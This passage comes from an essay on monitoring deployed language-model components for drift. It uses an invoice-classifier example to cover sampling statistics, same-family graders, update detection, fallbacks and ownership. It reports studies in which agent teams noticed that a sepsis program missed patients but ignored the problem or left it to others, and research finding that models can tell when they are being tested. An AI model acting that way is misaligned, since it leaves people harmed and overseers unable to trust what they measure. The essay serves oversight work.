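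The problem is older than language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) lists undeclared consumers and hidden feedback loops among the things that make machine-learning systems expensive to maintain. An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. In a hidden feedback loop, a model's output changes something in the world that later changes the model's inputs.

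Suppose a company uses a language model hosted by its supplier to read 10,000 invoices a day. For each invoice, the model returns the amount due and one of 12 expense categories. One program pays the amount and another uses the category in the company's accounts. The company accepts that about 2 percent of the categories are wrong. If that share rises to 5 percent, every reply still arrives on time and in the right format. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a travel assistant begins to ignore an instruction about non-stop flights after a quiet update, and warns that tools that monitor only errors and slow replies can't detect such drift.

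Some software hides the degradation, much as integral action does in a control loop. If a program keeps adjusting a fraud filter's threshold so that reviewers always get 100 cases a day, the count stays at 100 even if the filter gets much worse.

### Grading a sample

The amount due on an invoice should equal the line items plus tax, so a few lines of code can check all 10,000 amounts. This check is the closest equivalent to Syncrude's mass balance. Arithmetic can't check the category, so someone who knows the accounting rules has to grade a sample, preferably without seeing the model's answer first.

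The sample must be large enough to separate a real rise from bad luck. In a random batch of *n* outputs with a true error rate *p*, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model normally makes errors in 2 percent of its outputs, the error rate in batches of 200 has a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. Control charts usually set the alarm three standard deviations above normal, which here is 4.97 percent, so ten errors in a batch trigger it. If the true rate rises to 5 percent, a batch contains ten errors on average and triggers the alarm only 55 percent of the time. A batch from a healthy model triggers it 0.7 percent of the time.

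The number of outputs that puts a higher rate exactly at the limit is 9*p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the rise. At two minutes per invoice, this gives:

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Graded outputs needed | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,764 | 59 hours |
| 4% | 441 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 196 | 6.5 hours |
| 7% | 71 | 2.4 hours |

Small rises in the failure rate therefore take many graded tasks to detect, and so do changes in a component that already fails often. If a coding agent succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks, a fall of three percentage points takes 1,600 graded tasks to reach the limit.

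Suppose the company grades 200 invoices every Monday. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, the next batch is 3.5 days away on average, and each batch has a 55 percent chance of raising an alarm, so the average delay is a little over nine days. In that time, about 2,800 extra wrong categories enter the accounts. The company still has much more evidence than the refinery gets from one laboratory result a day, and it can get more by paying for more grading.

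An overall rate can also miss a change confined to one kind of input. If travel makes up 3 percent of invoices and the model starts to misfile half of those, the overall error rate rises only to about 3.4 percent, and a batch of 200 raises the alarm about 15 percent of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a preliminary run covering seven traits in which two shifted clearly while the overall score didn't move. A company that cares about one category should sample that category separately.

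All this assumes that an invoice has a correct category. Two accountants may disagree about whether a conference dinner is travel or entertainment, and if they disagree on 6 percent of invoices, switching graders could change the measured error rate more than drift does. Written rules and some double grading reduce the problem. For a summary, or a score for how promising a job applicant is, there may be no agreed correct answer, and then nothing corresponds to the laboratory measurement.

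Practitioners often complain that they lack the data to check deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected views from three workshops and 87 papers. It lists missing high-quality reference data as a barrier to monitoring, and cites research which found that true labels are often late, costly or unavailable after deployment. The report describes what experts find difficult but does not measure how many deployed systems have the problem.

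### A grader from the same family

Companies often use a second language model as the grader because it can grade every output cheaply. An imperfect grader can still detect a change. Suppose it misses 40 percent of real errors and wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct categories. The measured error rate is then 2.2 percent when the true rate is 2 percent (0.6 × 2 + 0.01 × 98) and about 4.0 percent when the true rate is 5 percent, so the rise is still visible. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change involves only errors the grader can't detect.

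A grader from the same family as the component is likely to have those blind spots where the component makes errors, because the two models probably share much of their training data and many of their tendencies. Suppose all of the extra errors come from a misreading that the grader shares, and it accepts every one of them. The measured error rate is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.01 × 95, or 2.2 percent again, while the true rate is 5 percent. The Millstone transmitters agreed with one another for the same reason. The biases may also change, because a supplier can update the grader and the component on the same day.

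Direct evidence on this point is limited. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents running on the same model review one another's code. The reviews did not reliably make the finished product safer, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The researchers used only Anthropic's Claude models, so their results don't show whether a reviewer from another model family would have done better.

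Kaplan calibrated a grader in a way that resembles the seeded-fault tests on gearboxes. He compared two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trained models on growing shares of harmful advice to see how small a shift the method could detect. The invoice company could run a simpler test by adding 50 invoices with known wrong categories to each batch. If the grader normally catches 30 of them and one week catches 15, the grader has changed. Planted errors only test for mistakes that somebody thought of, so people still need to grade some real outputs.

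### Checking the inputs

Range and format checks carry over directly. The company can reject a blank scan, an invoice in a language it never tested, or an amount 100 times what that supplier usually charges.

Statistical checks have counterparts too. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes two tests as the core of the standard drift-monitoring tools for language models. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as the lengths of invoices this month and last year, by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The Population Stability Index compares shares:

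index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If travel invoices rise from 20 to 30 percent of the total and everything else falls from 80 to 70, the population stability index is 0.054. Many users ignore values below 0.1, so they would ignore this change. If the model starts labeling some travel invoices as training and an equal number of training invoices as travel, the shares do not change and the index is zero.

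Like T² and Q, these tests can't detect a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct output. They also cover less of the input, because two invoices of the same length from the same supplier can differ in the wording that confuses the model. With a hosted model, the provider can also change the model while the invoices stay the same, whereas in a plant the process usually changes and the model stays fixed. No check on the invoices will detect a change to the model.

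Signals computed from the model's answers have not been a good substitute. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 dialogues of 100 turns each, using the older model GPT-4o-mini. A consistency score fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but the drop was slow and came long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, the score rose. The researchers also evaluated various signals as early warnings, and none passed any of their three tests. Newer models may hold up better over long conversations, but a team can't assume that a steady consistency score means steady accuracy.

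The same experiment suggests a way to prevent this kind of decay. Accuracy did not collapse when the model received a verified summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation. The invoice reader is protected automatically if it handles each invoice in a fresh request, but an agent that works for hours in one session is not.

### Updates without a work order

When a technician recalibrates a thermometer, a work order records the date, so an engineer who sees the bias jump can look it up. Software libraries are similar, since developers choose when to adopt a new numbered version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with hosted language models, whose suppliers can change the weights, the safety policies or the serving computers behind the same address. It cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests.

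Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often such changes happen in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it gives every possible token a probability, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to each service every hour, asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities in one 24-hour window with those in the next. Log probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, because the same model runs on different machines alongside other customers' requests, so the researchers flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

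Researchers followed 189 AI services from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because their weights are public. The researchers found none in the 19 OpenAI services. When they asked four of the suppliers about suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

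The method costs about 14 cents a year for each service, but only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach on one large marketplace return the numbers it needs. It also can't tell an improvement from a decline. One of the 37 changes probably affected only the way the software turned tokens into text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which tackles the same task for users with no access to the model's internals, also tests only whether the model has changed.

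Zhai and Shardt's method for soft sensors rests on the same idea, since it compares a sensor with a copy of its original model. It would also miss a drop in accuracy caused by the company buying a new kind of service, because the model would not have changed. A company therefore needs both the hourly "x", to detect a new model, and the graded sample, to detect new kinds of invoices.

Quality can also fall when the supplier changes the software around the model but not the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three such changes to its coding agent.

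| Change | Effect | In force | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 | User feedback |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition | March 26 to April 10 | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| Instruction to keep replies short | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation | April 16 to 20 | Wider tests during the investigation |

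The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own use of the product. Staff were partly using a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their sessions. The instruction about short replies had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic credits its users with making it possible to find and fix the problems. This is the part that should worry a company whose consumer is a program, because an accounting system files no complaints. (Anthropic says that its direct programming interface was not affected.)

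What looks like the same model can also behave differently depending on how it is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between ChatGPT's chat window and its API, so testing one gives only weak evidence about the other. It also reports large changes in the API's results between mid-August and early October.

A company that uses a supplier's model can ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, log which version answered each request, and test the component on a stored set of graded invoices before changing a prompt. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to its coding agent's standing instructions, and plans waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might lower quality. When comparing runs, the company must allow for random variation in the answers. Kaplan cites a comparison in which the same model version gave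 different answers on repeated runs 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another.

Bias updates mostly do not transfer. An engineer can add 0.3 to a C5 estimate but cannot add a constant to a category label such as "travel". The method still works for numerical scores, such as a fraud score that is too high. For categories, the closest equivalent is editing the prompt, which is more like refitting the whole model because one new sentence can change answers unrelated to the original error.

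Unlike a linear regression, a capable model may recognize the stored test set as a test. Kaplan cites research which found that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Test recognition matters most when testing an agent's conduct, and probably matters little when the input is an invoice, because an invoice looks the same in a test as in use. Kaplan's questions looked like test questions, and he found no sign that this affected his results, though he couldn't rule it out. Drawing the graded sample from live traffic avoids most of the problem.

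Whether drift shows up can also depend on a model's settings. Kaplan trained a model that can reason before it answers, one of two in his study, on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. These were small models with drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. But if a company tests a component with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money, the tests may not show how the component behaves in use.

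### A flag and a fallback

A validity flag is easy to add to an AI component, but deciding what should set it is hard. The model's stated confidence is a poor drift detector because, as Kaplan explains, it comes from the same parameters whose change is in question. The flag should instead depend on outside evidence, such as the arithmetic check on the amount or the latest graded batch. As on the column, it should also expire, for example when nobody has graded a batch for two weeks.

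The refinery can fall back on a temperature controller that uses slightly more reflux. The invoice company may have nothing comparable. Reviewing all 10,000 daily invoices by hand, at two minutes each, would take 333 hours, the work of about 42 full-time staff whom the company does not have. A workable fallback has to be narrower. People could check only invoices above a certain value, and the rest could go into an "unclassified" account until the company fixes the problem.

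Returning to the previous version is the simplest fallback when a company's own change caused the problem. For example, Anthropic withdrew its instruction about short replies four days after introducing it. A customer can restore its own earlier prompts, but it can return to an older model only if the supplier still runs it.

The company can also have a model from another supplier on standby, and should keep it in use, like the fallback in Luo and colleagues' chiller trials. The invoice company could send 500 invoices a day to both models, which would test the standby and produce a daily disagreement rate. Like the reliance index in chip making, that rate serves only as a warning, because both models can make the same mistake.

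For agents, a fallback often comes too late. By the time somebody clears the flag, an agent may already have sent a payment or deleted a file, and the next program may have acted on the result. Such actions are more like the finished wafer than the liquid in the column, because they are hard to undo. A delay before irreversible steps would help, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

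Most of the evidence on this question is opinion. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once monitoring finds an anomaly, and others wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. The joint guidance of December 2025 recommends that industrial plants set such thresholds but gives no figures.

### A named owner

The best experimental evidence concerns ownership. Srinivasan and colleagues asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test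 set, 28 have sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95 percent brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, is therefore little help in predicting how a team will do on another task.

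Another model then read the agents' transcripts to see what had gone wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, and some ignored it or left it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when bystanders each expect another person to help. The table compares several arrangements with the plain team of nine, with results averaged across models.

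| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (points) | Share of the gain explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. That permission probably mattered as much as the title. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor telling them to report concerns to the manager reliably closed the gap. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, which would explain why it combined well with a lead.

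On the recommender, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. For another, the lead and document together closed the gap only partly. A Claude model read the transcripts, so the evidence about the agents' behavior depends on a grader from the same model family. The main result does not depend on that grader, because the researchers scored each program against patient records with known outcomes.

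For the invoice company, the equivalent is one person who is responsible for the categories from the scanned page to the accounts and can switch the model off without asking the teams on either side. Otherwise the team that runs the model may monitor only its uptime while the accounting team assumes someone has checked the categories. At Byron, several groups reviewed the meters for years, and each review ended with the correction still in use.

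The owner also needs a list of every program that reads the model's output. Suppose a forecasting program has started using the expense categories to set next year's travel budget. When the company switches the model off, the accounts go to "unclassified" as planned, and travel spending in the forecaster's data falls to zero. Sculley and colleagues call such a program an undeclared consumer. It is hard to find from the model's side because reading a database leaves little trace. Requiring each program to have its own access key would keep the list up to date automatically.

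### How loose is the analogy?

One reasonable objection is that soft sensors and language models have little in common. A soft sensor has a few weights and one output in one unit, and its errors differ mainly in size. A language model's errors differ in kind, so an average hides important differences. For example, one invoice paid a hundred times over may cost more than 300 wrong category labels. Physical laws also limit how wrong an estimate for a column can be before other plant readings look odd, but few such laws apply to text.

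Rao and colleagues note that the automated monitoring tools developed for traditional machine learning cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need, which is some reason to doubt that these practices carry over. But they also report a concern that researchers may be overlooking useful monitoring methods from outside AI because other fields describe them in different terms.

How well these practices carry over depends mostly on how hard an output is to grade. The invoice reader chooses from 12 categories and an accountant can grade each choice in two minutes, so the control chart works just as it would in a factory. If an agent's task takes an expert an hour to grade, a batch of 200 takes five working weeks, and by then the supplier may have changed the model. The sepsis experiment suggests a faster approach. Judging how the agents had behaved required reading every transcript,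 but judging the program they delivered only required testing it on 100 patient records and counting the results. Where agents produce something that software can test, a plant-style check on the product is practical, but it won't catch harm done along the way, such as an agent copying patient data somewhere it shouldn't.
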